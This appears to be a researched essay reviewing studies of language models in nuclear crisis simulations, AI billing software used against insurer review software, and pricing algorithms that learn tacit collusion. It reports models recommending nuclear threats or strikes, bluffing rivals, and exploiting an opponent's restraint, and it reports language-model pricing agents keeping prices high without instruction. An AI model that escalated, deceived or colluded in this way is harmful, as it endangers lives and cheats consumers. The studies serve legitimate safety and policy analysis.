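*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models single questions to see what they recommend when nobody is reacting to them. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario asks what a named country should do and offers five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

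In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2%. A model's recommendations in a crisis did little to predict its recommendations in other scenarios. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

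The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of questions. A government that asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

Repetition partly explains the difference between under 2% in these answers and 95% in Payne's games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include one. Repetition could account for about half of Payne's figure. Interaction may explain some of the rest, but so may the scoring rules, the more extreme briefings and the different models.

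### Separating interaction from a model's own leaning

Payne's best evidence on this question comes from three games with the same scenario, in which allies were watching to see whether each country would back down. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and never went above 125. Its game against Claude peaked at 575, and a game between Claude and Gemini peaked at 850.

Most of the difference between the two games reflects Claude's tendency to escalate rather than the pairing. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have made the move to 575. GPT-5.2's peak rose by at most two rungs when it faced a more aggressive rival. With one game per pairing, some of the difference could also be chance.

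Reputation is better evidence of interaction because it depends on the other side's past actions. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Claude's notes cited this record as a reason to push harder, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Rivera and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice, so the notes are imperfect evidence.

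When there was a deadline, the same reputation misled GPT-5.2's rivals. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with deadlines, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would set off a nuclear test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened an all-out attack (850) and won.

In the game that ended with the accident on turn 19, Gemini forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 had signalled a nuclear threat on the previous turn and then fought conventionally, so there was some reason to forecast another bluff. This time GPT-5.2's signal matched its choice of 725. However, as Payne describes the turn order, each side received the other's signal only on the following turn, so the warning came too late for Gemini to use and the game's design was partly responsible for the wrong forecast.

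A deadline is one of the game's rules and could make a model more aggressive even against an opponent that never reacts. Payne also acknowledges that the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. In one deadline scenario, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A model might escalate after reading this whether or not it had 15 turns left.

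A better design would use the test from the booksellers' case, which replaces the rival with one that does not react. Each model would play the same scenario many times against a fixed script of moves, which would show its own leaning. Half of the runs would add one stronger move to the script, and the difference in the model's next move would measure its reaction. Suppose an extra 100 points in the script raises one model's next move by 80 points on average and the other's by 150. The loop gain between them would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and a live game should escalate. If the second model's move rose by only 90 points, the gain would be 0.72, and any escalation in a live game would have to come from the models' leanings or the rules. Repeating these runs with and without a deadline, in otherwise identical scenarios, would isolate the effect of time pressure.

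When Rivera and colleagues prevented the nations from sending messages, the average escalation score did not change significantly. The nations could still see each other's actions, so this result fits the view that systems can escalate together without communicating, but it does not show how strongly they reacted to each other.

### Comparison with human players

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The humans and models separately played advisers to the US president in a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. After their first recommendations, the president used a new AI-enabled weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players then had to respond to China, which was randomly assigned either to seek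 escalation or to try to preserve the status quo.

The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans. GPT-3.5 was about as likely as the experts to choose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

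The models switched from de-escalating to aggressive choices more often than the human teams did. Among human teams that made a de-escalating choice in the first round, 65% made an aggressive one in the second. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the difference from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

The models also failed to reproduce the disagreement found in human teams. Each model wrote a discussion among six imagined advisers, who rarely disagreed even when the instructions stressed that they should. Describing all six as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

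This study partly follows the scripted design because China's response was random. The experts and all three models changed their choices depending on how China behaved, so both react to an opponent. But the scripted China never responded to their choices, so the experiment could not produce a spiral. The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues have no human players for comparison.

### Objections to the experiments

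The game's rules and prompts may explain part of the escalation. This is a serious concern for Payne's tournament, which rewarded the side that chose the higher rung and let a side win if it alone launched an all-out nuclear attack. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself under the same rules without going beyond nuclear warnings. The models in the benchmark also recommended nuclear threats fairly often, even though it gave no reward for force. The readiness to threaten therefore seems to come largely from the models, while the frequent nuclear strikes may come more from the game.

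The effects of wording are hard to predict. When Lamparth and colleagues added to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect, with the share averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be strategically appropriate because countries have different nuclear policies.

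Another objection is that the models know they are playing a game and would be more careful in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions had real consequences, then ran a version that described everything as a simulation with no effect on human lives. If concern for real people had been restraining the models, they should have escalated more in the second version. The average escalation scores did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent actions. But the models could have recognised both versions as fiction, and GPT-4-Base once gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning. These tests also used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about newer ones.

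Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but none of these four studies had a human leader decide whether to act on a model's advice. A leader could reject a reckless recommendation, but Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who come to rely on a model may follow it with little thought.

Partial restraint by both leaders might not stop escalation. If each side's model recommends 50% more force than its side has just received, and both leaders follow the advice, the loop gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, meaning that force more than doubles with each full exchange. If both leaders accept only half of the recommended increase, the gain is still 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. The conflict would then grow by more than half with every exchange, even though each leader would believe that they had moderated the advice.

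## Hospital billing software against insurer review software

Researchers built both opponents in the crisis simulations, but American hospitals and insurers have bought their software separately, each to protect its own income. The two sets of programs now process the same bills. The evidence comes from real claims and payments, although many of the organisations that analyse it have a stake in the findings.

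### From the doctor's note to the appeal

A provider is the hospital or clinician that delivers care and bills for it, and a payer is the insurer or public programme that pays. The payer does not see the treatment, so it relies on billing codes, which depend on what the clinician wrote down. Two accurate notes about the same treatment can lead to different payments if one is more detailed.

Suppose a woman gives birth in hospital and loses more blood than usual. An ambient scribe, a program that listens to clinicians and patients and drafts the clinical note, records that she felt dizzy. A coding program scans the note and her laboratory results, finds a low blood count and proposes an extra diagnosis of acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding. Someone on the billing staff accepts it.

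The extra code can increase what the hospital is paid, as Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. US hospitals mostly receive a fixed payment for each admission, which depends on its diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many groups have a better-paid tier for patients with complications, because such patients usually need more care. Adding a code for anaemia can move the birth into that tier even if the hospital did nothing differently.

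The hospital then sends the claim, and the insurer's software checks it. The insurer may pay in full, ask for records, deny the claim or downcode it, which means paying for a less complex case than the hospital billed. The hospital can accept the lower payment or appeal with more evidence.

Billing for office visits follows the same pattern in a simpler form. Doctors bill each visit at one of five levels, based on how difficult the decisions were or how long the visit took. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes insurers' algorithms that compare doctors with others who treat similar patients and lower high-level codes that do not seem to fit the notes. The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that some of these programs cut payments without reviewing the notes.

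Hospitals took up these tools quickly. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 federal survey in which nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI. Of 43 non-profit hospital organisations surveyed separately that autumn, 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient scribes, and 45% were doing the same with programs that assign codes automatically.

### A request for approval before treatment

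Prior authorization requires the payer to approve certain treatments in advance, so disputes take place before the patient receives care. PHTI says this may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%.

For example, a doctor wants 18 sessions of physical therapy for a patient. The doctor's staff must first check whether the patient's insurer requires approval. Four large US insurers together require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. The staff then send a form and a justification. The insurer's guideline supports only 12 sessions, so its reviewer refuses the request, and the staff must send more information, appeal or accept 12 sessions.

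Doctors can now use AI to fill in the form, draft the justification and write the appeal. Insurers use it to sort requests by complexity and advise the reviewer, though some states require a clinician to make the final decision on a denial.

According to PHTI, insurers initially deny about one request in ten. Medicare Advantage consists of private plans that the US government pays to cover older people. Providers or patients appeal 12% of denials in these plans and win 82% of those appeals. At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to about 100 denials, 12 appeals and 10 reversals. Nobody appeals the other 88 denials, so they stand.

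Software that writes an appeal in seconds could increase the number of appeals. If half of the denials were appealed and the success rate held, there would be 41 reversals instead of 10. The success rate would probably fall, since people presumably appeal their strongest cases first, but some patients would still get care they now go without. The insurer would have 50 appeals to review instead of 12, which would give it a good reason to automate its reviews.

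Each round of submission costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If software halves the cost of a round but doubles the number of rounds, the total cost stays the same. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions", and several participants in PHTI's workshop said they had already seen "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages about a single request.

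### Why both sides automate and both can lose

In a simple model, a provider and a payer can each make a sensible purchase and both end up worse off. Suppose each can buy a tool that costs 2 and shifts 5 from the other side to its owner. The provider gets the 5 as extra payment from more detailed coding, while the payer saves it through stricter review. Each cell below gives the provider's result first and the payer's second.

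| | Payer does not automate | Payer automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider does not automate** | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| **Provider automates** | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the payer has no tool, the provider gains 3 by buying one. If the payer has a tool, the provider loses 2 with its own tool and 5 without. The provider therefore does better by automating in either case, and by the same reasoning so does the payer. When both automate, the two shifts of 5 cancel out, and each side is worse off by the 2 it spent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

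The size of the shift determines whether the contest begins, because nobody would pay 2 for a tool that shifted only 1. But it doesn't affect the final loss. If each tool shifted 50, both sides would still end at −2.

The model leaves out the staff time that the tools save. If each tool also saved its owner 3 in staff time, both sides would gain, ending at +1. Companies expect savings of this kind, though their own forecasts cover far more than billing. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has said that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million, CNA reported in March 2026.

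The model also has only two players. An insurer that pays more for the same care can raise premiums the following year, so employers and patients bear part of the loss that the table shows for the payer. Patients who owe a percentage of each bill pay more immediately.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 700 industry executives, estimated that providers spent far more on AI than insurers in 2025: about $1 billion by health systems and $280 million by outpatient providers, compared with about $50 million by insurers. The insurer figure probably misses much of their spending, since UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026.

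### From higher codes to automatic downcoding

The payoff table describes one purchase by each side, but in practice the two sides keep adjusting to each other. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how this "coding arms race" could develop. Scribes produce fuller notes, which support higher codes. Insurers respond with audits, automatic downcoding or lower base rates when contracts come up for renewal. A provider that loses income this way then has more reason to document every detail that might support a higher code.

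In October 2025 Cigna began lowering many visits billed at level 4 or 5 by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one, and Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. PHTI reports that several insurers have since paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators.

There is also some evidence that providers adopt software in response to insurers. HCA's chief financial officer described its AI tools as a response "to the growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". Insurers say they are responding to providers, so each side can describe its own software as a defence, like the two navies in the strait. The chief executive of Centene, which mainly covers people on low incomes, said in September 2025 that in some places patients who arrived at emergency departments with a fever suddenly all had sepsis,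 a life-threatening reaction to infection.

When an insurer cuts base rates to offset the higher billing that comes with scribes, practices without scribes are paid less too, which gives them a reason to buy one. Suppose an insurer pays $90 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4 visit, and a typical practice bills 50 of each, for a total of $11,000. Most practices then buy scribes and bill 40 level 3 visits and 60 level 4 visits, for a total of $11,400. To return to its old spending, the insurer cuts both rates by 3.5%. A practice with no scribe still bills 50 of each but now receives about $10,614, which is $386 less than before. Buying a scribe is the obvious way to recover the money. PHTI notes that providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

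Insurers' interests also reverse when they are paid more for sicker patients. The government pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses. AHA points out that insurers who accuse hospitals of exaggeration have described their own members as sicker when this raised their income. It cites a 2025 report in which MedPAC, the body that advises Congress on Medicare, said exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. An insurer can therefore run software that looks for extra diagnoses in one part of its business and software that challenges them in another.

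Nobody has published a measurement of the loop gain. Measuring it would require comparing hospitals' coding for an insurer that had just begun downcoding with their coding for insurers that had not. Unlike the price of the fly book, codes have a ceiling. A practice that already bills every visit at level 5 cannot go higher, so any further contest has to take place through appeals, audits and rates.

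### The insurers' estimates

The largest spending estimates come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of 34 insurers that together cover about one in three Americans. Its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, carried out the research by Wennberg and colleagues. According to BenefitsPRO (2026), BCBSA and some of its member companies own Blue Health Intelligence. The insurers also paid the claims and supplied the data.

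Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals where coding rose fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The researchers attribute about a fifth of that increase, roughly 1.8 percentage points, to higher coding without a matching increase in care.

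To isolate the effect of coding on spending, they compared actual costs with what costs would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its earlier level. This removes the effect of price rises. But as they describe it, the calculation counts every additional complex admission as a coding effect, including admissions of patients who really were sicker.

Their strongest evidence comes from comparing a diagnosis with its treatment. Severe anaemia after childbirth often requires a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. The table shows the share of maternity admissions with each.

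| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing group, recorded anaemia tripled while transfusions rose by half. The researchers estimated that this one code added $22 million in spending.

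BCBSA's headline figures are much larger. In March 2026 it estimated that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. The announcement gives no method for either number, and neither appears in the paper by Wennberg and colleagues. *Payer study* (2026), an article from the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), later reported without that qualification that AI coding "drove" the whole combined $2.3 billion.

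In September 2026 BCBSA released a second analysis, which put the cost to its own companies at about $942 million over two years. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that this included $653 million for more than 55,000 additional complex cases, or about $11,800 each. The two analyses cover different periods and different groups of payers, so the new figure is not a revision of the old one.

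The September analysis also compared coding with care in bowel surgery. Hospitals with the fastest coding growth billed more of these operations as complex, but their use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations was similar or lower, and their patients' stays were similar or shorter. These four measures together are stronger evidence than transfusions alone.

Neither analysis establishes that AI caused the change. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from the timing and from press releases in which hospitals announce new tools. A press release, like a patent, shows that a tool exists, but not that a hospital used it on a particular claim. Wennberg and colleagues also cite research that found the same upward drift in coding in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, before these tools arrived, when people did the coding by hand.

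### The reply that doctors used to write too little

Companies that sell hospital billing software say it corrects years of under-documentation, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. A busy doctor may treat a patient's diabetes and kidney disease but write down only the diabetes. A tool that adds the kidney disease raises the bill and makes the record more accurate.

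Shawn Stack of HFMA makes the same argument about childbirth. He says doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron, medication or observation, so the diagnosis is not wrong just because the patient did not receive a transfusion.

The insurers' own numbers partly support him. The hospitals with fast-growing anaemia codes started at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere, which is consistent with under-documentation. Catching up with the other hospitals would have brought them to about 8.2%, but they reached 12.3%, so catching up could explain about half of the increase. For complex admissions in general, it could explain about two thirds, because the fastest-growing hospitals also started below the rest.

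An audit at one hospital system suggests that both sides are partly right. The share of the system's maternity admissions coded with this anaemia rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. A local Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician review a set of cases and found that under 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, properly diagnosed anaemia made up less than 4.7% of admissions. The system may therefore have missed some cases in 2022, but most of the new codes would have been wrong. However, the insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

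The AHA argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 and calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it would rise whether patients were sicker or hospitals coded more aggressively.

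Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 for new ones. Trilliant, a firm that advises providers, payers and drugmakers, attributes this mainly to better documentation. The study has no comparison group, much of the period it covers was before hospitals widely adopted the scribes, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021.

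Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because a uniform increase across unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. Although fraud requires intent, a uniform increase can happen without it. If several vendors build tools to find every code that the same payment rules allow, hospitals that buy them will shift in the same direction without any contact. The similarity between the six systems is therefore no evidence that the new codes are accurate.

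### An independent study of AI scribes

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) had better data on who used the tools. It covered 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. About 45% of the physicians adopted an AI scribe. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks, which removes trends that affected everyone, such as new billing rules.

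Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, or 5.8% more according to UCSF. Medicare uses these units to price physicians' work, and at its 2025 prices the difference comes to $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims.

Higher coding seems to account for only a small part of the increase. The value of each visit rose by 0.04 units, and physicians in the sample averaged roughly ten visits a week, so higher coding would produce about 0.4 of the 1.81-unit weekly increase. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so most of the rest probably came from additional visits, where the spending paid for care that patients received.

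Vendors' figures are several times higher. PHTI cites a report on one vendor's product in which a hospital system gained an average of $1,004 a month per provider, or about $12,000 a year. Another vendor claims $13,000. NIHCM's *Research Insights* puts the cost of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. A scribe would therefore not pay for itself at Medicare prices by Holmgren and colleagues' estimate. This may help explain why vendors that once promised to save doctors' time now advertise revenue, a change that Dai and colleagues document.

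The study is a limited test of the coding contest. It covers one academic centre, where physicians chose whether to use a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher value per visit reflected more care, more accurate codes or exaggeration. They studied outpatient notes, whereas the insurers' most detailed evidence concerns programs that search hospital records for extra diagnoses. The data also end six months before Cigna's downcoding began, so the lack of extra denials does not show how insurers respond now.

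### Added activity, cost and delay

PHTI's report concludes that providers' use of AI is "increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending". Its main source is a January 2026 workshop with senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies, who spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name. Insurers described an immediate jump in coding when hospitals switched the tools on. Health systems and insurers agreed about much of what was happening despite their opposing interests, which adds some weight to their accounts, but they were reporting impressions rather than measurements.

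There is strong evidence that coding intensity has risen. The rise appears in insurers' claims, in Trilliant's data and in research from before the tools existed. AI's share of the rise is far less certain. The independent estimate for scribes is small, and the large estimates come from companies that pay the bills. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March 2026 that the explanation is probably somewhere between more complex care and higher spending for the same care.

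Insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up individual steps of the paperwork. PHTI, drawing on a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs* by Michelle Mello and colleagues, finds no evidence yet that this lowers the average cost of processing a claim once the price of the software is included. In the payoff table's terms, nobody has shown that the staff time saved is worth more than the 2 that each side spends.

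Mello and colleagues' title contrasts promises of efficiency with the risk of "supercharged flaws", and the 82% success rate of appeals shows how either could happen. Insurers evidently cannot defend many of their first decisions. A program that checked each request against the written criteria could catch such mistakes before the patient heard about them, but one that learned from past decisions could repeat them faster and in larger numbers.

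The effect on patients' waiting times is the least certain. Exchanges over prior authorization delayed care long before AI, which could lengthen the delay by adding rounds or shorten it by making each round faster. A federal rule requires many government-funded plans to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days, but a quick refusal that leads to an appeal does not speed up treatment.

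The most encouraging figures come from a tool that shows doctors the insurer's requirements during the visit. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. These results are self-reported and concern requests where paperwork was the obstacle. The tool would not resolve a real disagreement over whether a patient needs 12 sessions or 18.

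Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for older Americans, has historically not used prior authorization to limit care. It is now testing AI-supported prior authorization on a limited set of services with a high risk of waste, in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). PHTI's account from April 2026 gives no approval rates or waiting times.

An approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. If WISeR approved 90% of requests immediately, it would have caused little delay but might also have prevented little waste, unless doctors had stopped asking for doubtful treatments. If it approved the same 90% only after several exchanges, patients would have waited for care that Medicare was going to pay for anyway. To tell these cases apart, Medicare would have to publish the number of exchanges per request and the days from request to treatment, alongside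 the same figures for comparable places outside the pilot.

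## Whether pricing algorithms can learn to keep insurance premiums high

When the billing contest raises an insurer's costs, competition from other insurers limits how much it can raise premiums. Pricing software could weaken that competition. If each insurer's program learns that cutting premiums is unprofitable, tacit collusion could keep premiums high. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so it might not apply.

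The evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high comes from simulated markets and petrol stations. None of the studies described below covers insurance, so they are not direct evidence that insurers' algorithms collude. They do explain how such collusion would work, and therefore which features of insurance would help or prevent it.

### How a Q-learning program sets a price

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Suppose two insurers sell similar policies and each lets a Q-learning program set its premium. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every premium it could charge. A situation is the pair of premiums that the two insurers charged in the last period. Each cell holds a Q-value, which is the program's estimate of the total profit from charging that premium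 in that situation, with later profits counting for less.

In each period, the program finds the row for the current situation. It usually charges the premium with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes it explores by charging a random one. It then records its profit and the rival's premium, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

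Here s is the situation, a is the premium charged and π is the profit earned. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the row for the new situation, s′. The discount factor, δ, sets how much that future value counts today. The learning rate, α, sets how far a single result moves the estimate.

For example, suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. A cell holds 300, the insurer earns 18, and the best Q-value in the next row is 320. The result is worth 18 + 0.95 × 320 = 322, which is more than the estimate of 300, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 322 = 303.3.

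The program chooses premiums at random less often as time passes. A common rule sets the chance of a random premium at e^(−βt) after t periods. If β is 0.000004, about two thirds of premiums are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

Researchers measure the outcome with the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

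Suppose each of two insurers would earn 10 under normal competition and 20 if they set their premiums jointly, as a monopoly would. If each actually earns 18, the profit gain is (18 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.8, or 80%. A gain of 0% means normal competition and 100% means perfect collusion.

### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each seller's product cost 1 to supply, and customers favoured the cheaper product, but not all of them switched to it. The price would have been about 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. The programs chose among 15 prices covering slightly more than this range, so each program's table had 225 rows, one for each pair of prices, and 3,375 cells. The programs started with no information about the market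 and could not communicate.

The profit gain averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the 1,000 runs the researchers examined most closely. The two programs settled on the same constant price in just over a quarter of these runs. In the others, they charged different prices, repeated a cycle of prices, or both.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned to. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases recovering after five to seven periods. The cut lowered the profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

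The size of the response hardly depended on the size of the price cut. A 2% cut from 1.78 drew the same 13% response as a 20% cut. A small cut grows at first and then dies out, unlike a change in a feedback loop with a fixed gain.

### Why punishment matters

Many economists use the word collusion only when sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Prices can also be high because a pricing program has learned badly, and the two kinds of high prices develop differently over time.

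In the earlier example, where the insurers earn 18 each, suppose one could earn 24 by undercutting the other. If the rival never reacts, the undercutter gains 6 in every period, and the high premium lasts only until the program or a manager discovers this. If the rival cuts its own premium and the two recover gradually, the undercutter might earn 24, 11, 13, 15 and 17 over five periods. That totals 80, but it would have earned 90 by leaving its premium alone, so the high premium can last even if both programs have learned well.

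Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs kept prices high by limiting output. The effect was larger when the programs had no memory of past moves and ignored future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival for past moves, so the high prices probably came from poor learning.

Calvano and colleagues ran a similar check on their own programs, and the results were what genuine collusion would produce. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs without memory also made only small gains. Rounding prices to the 15 permitted values could account for a gain of up to about 12%, and so for most of these small gains.

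### Unfamiliar rivals

The punishments work only between programs that have learned together. When Calvano and colleagues gave each trained program a new partner, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. As the programs went on learning, it recovered to a somewhat lower level than before. This took less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

A company would probably train its pricing program in a simulation before using it on customers. To test what would happen next, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained many pairs of programs in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, then matched programs from different pairs and stopped them from learning further. The profit gain was between 70% and 87% in training, but it fell to about the competitive level against unfamiliar rivals and stayed there.

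Two pairs of pricing programs can settle on the same high price but learn different ways of punishing a price cut and returning to the high price afterwards. If a program from one pair then competes with a program from the other, its usual way of returning to high prices may trigger punishment from its new rival. The two language models trained on opposite conventions for clearing the road failed in a similar way.

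When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep learning, much of the collusion returned, but they judged that it took too long to be practical in a real market. The difference between their result and the quicker recovery in the earlier study is partly one of emphasis, since 100,000 periods is fast for Q-learning but slow for a business.

They also found that the high prices carried over to new rivals in some markets when each program could see only its own last price. However, a fixed strategy that depends only on its own last price cannot respond to a rival's price cut. These high prices would fail the punishment test, and a rival that was still learning could undercut them freely.

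Differences between the programs are another obstacle to keeping prices high. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that it was difficult for all sellers to reach high profits when their programs had different learning settings. A more complex program that also modelled its rivals' behaviour restored the high profits. With simple programs, competitors may need to make the same design choices, which is more likely if they buy from the same vendor.

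### Faster learning methods

Q-learning is slow because it updates only one cell of its table at a time. Calvano and colleagues needed between 400,000 and several million periods for the programs to settle, although profits started rising much earlier. If prices change every hour, a million periods is about 114 years. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

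Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. This method uses neural networks instead of a table, so the result of charging one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. Some pairs of algorithms learned to sustain high prices with punishments within 50,000 periods, or almost six years if prices are set hourly.

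However, the collusion was weaker and less reliable. The average profit gain was about 30%, less than the roughly 40% that sellers would have gained by choosing prices at random from the permitted range. Only 36% of forced price cuts were unprofitable. That share is a poor measure of how much the programs had learned to punish price cuts, because it had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and a cut could gain little anyway. But most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent, so a company might never notice that it could do better by undercutting.

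Results conflict for another modern method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that PPO generally ended closer to competitive prices than Q-learning did. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO led to prices above the monopoly level on average. Frick reports profit gains above 80% with PPO in around 5,000 periods, but the programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so punishment was not what kept prices high.

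The design of the simulated market may explain some of the conflict. In the demand formula that Schlechtinger and colleagues use, total sales do not fall when all sellers raise prices together, which favours high prices. Knowing which learning method a company uses is therefore not enough to predict whether its prices will be collusive.

### Language models that set prices

The objection about time is much weaker for a language model, which does not have to learn a market from nothing. In the best-known experiment, by Fish and colleagues (2024), language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or receiving any instruction about coordination, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Small changes in the wording of the prompt changed how far prices rose. The agents' written plans often included concerns about starting a price war.

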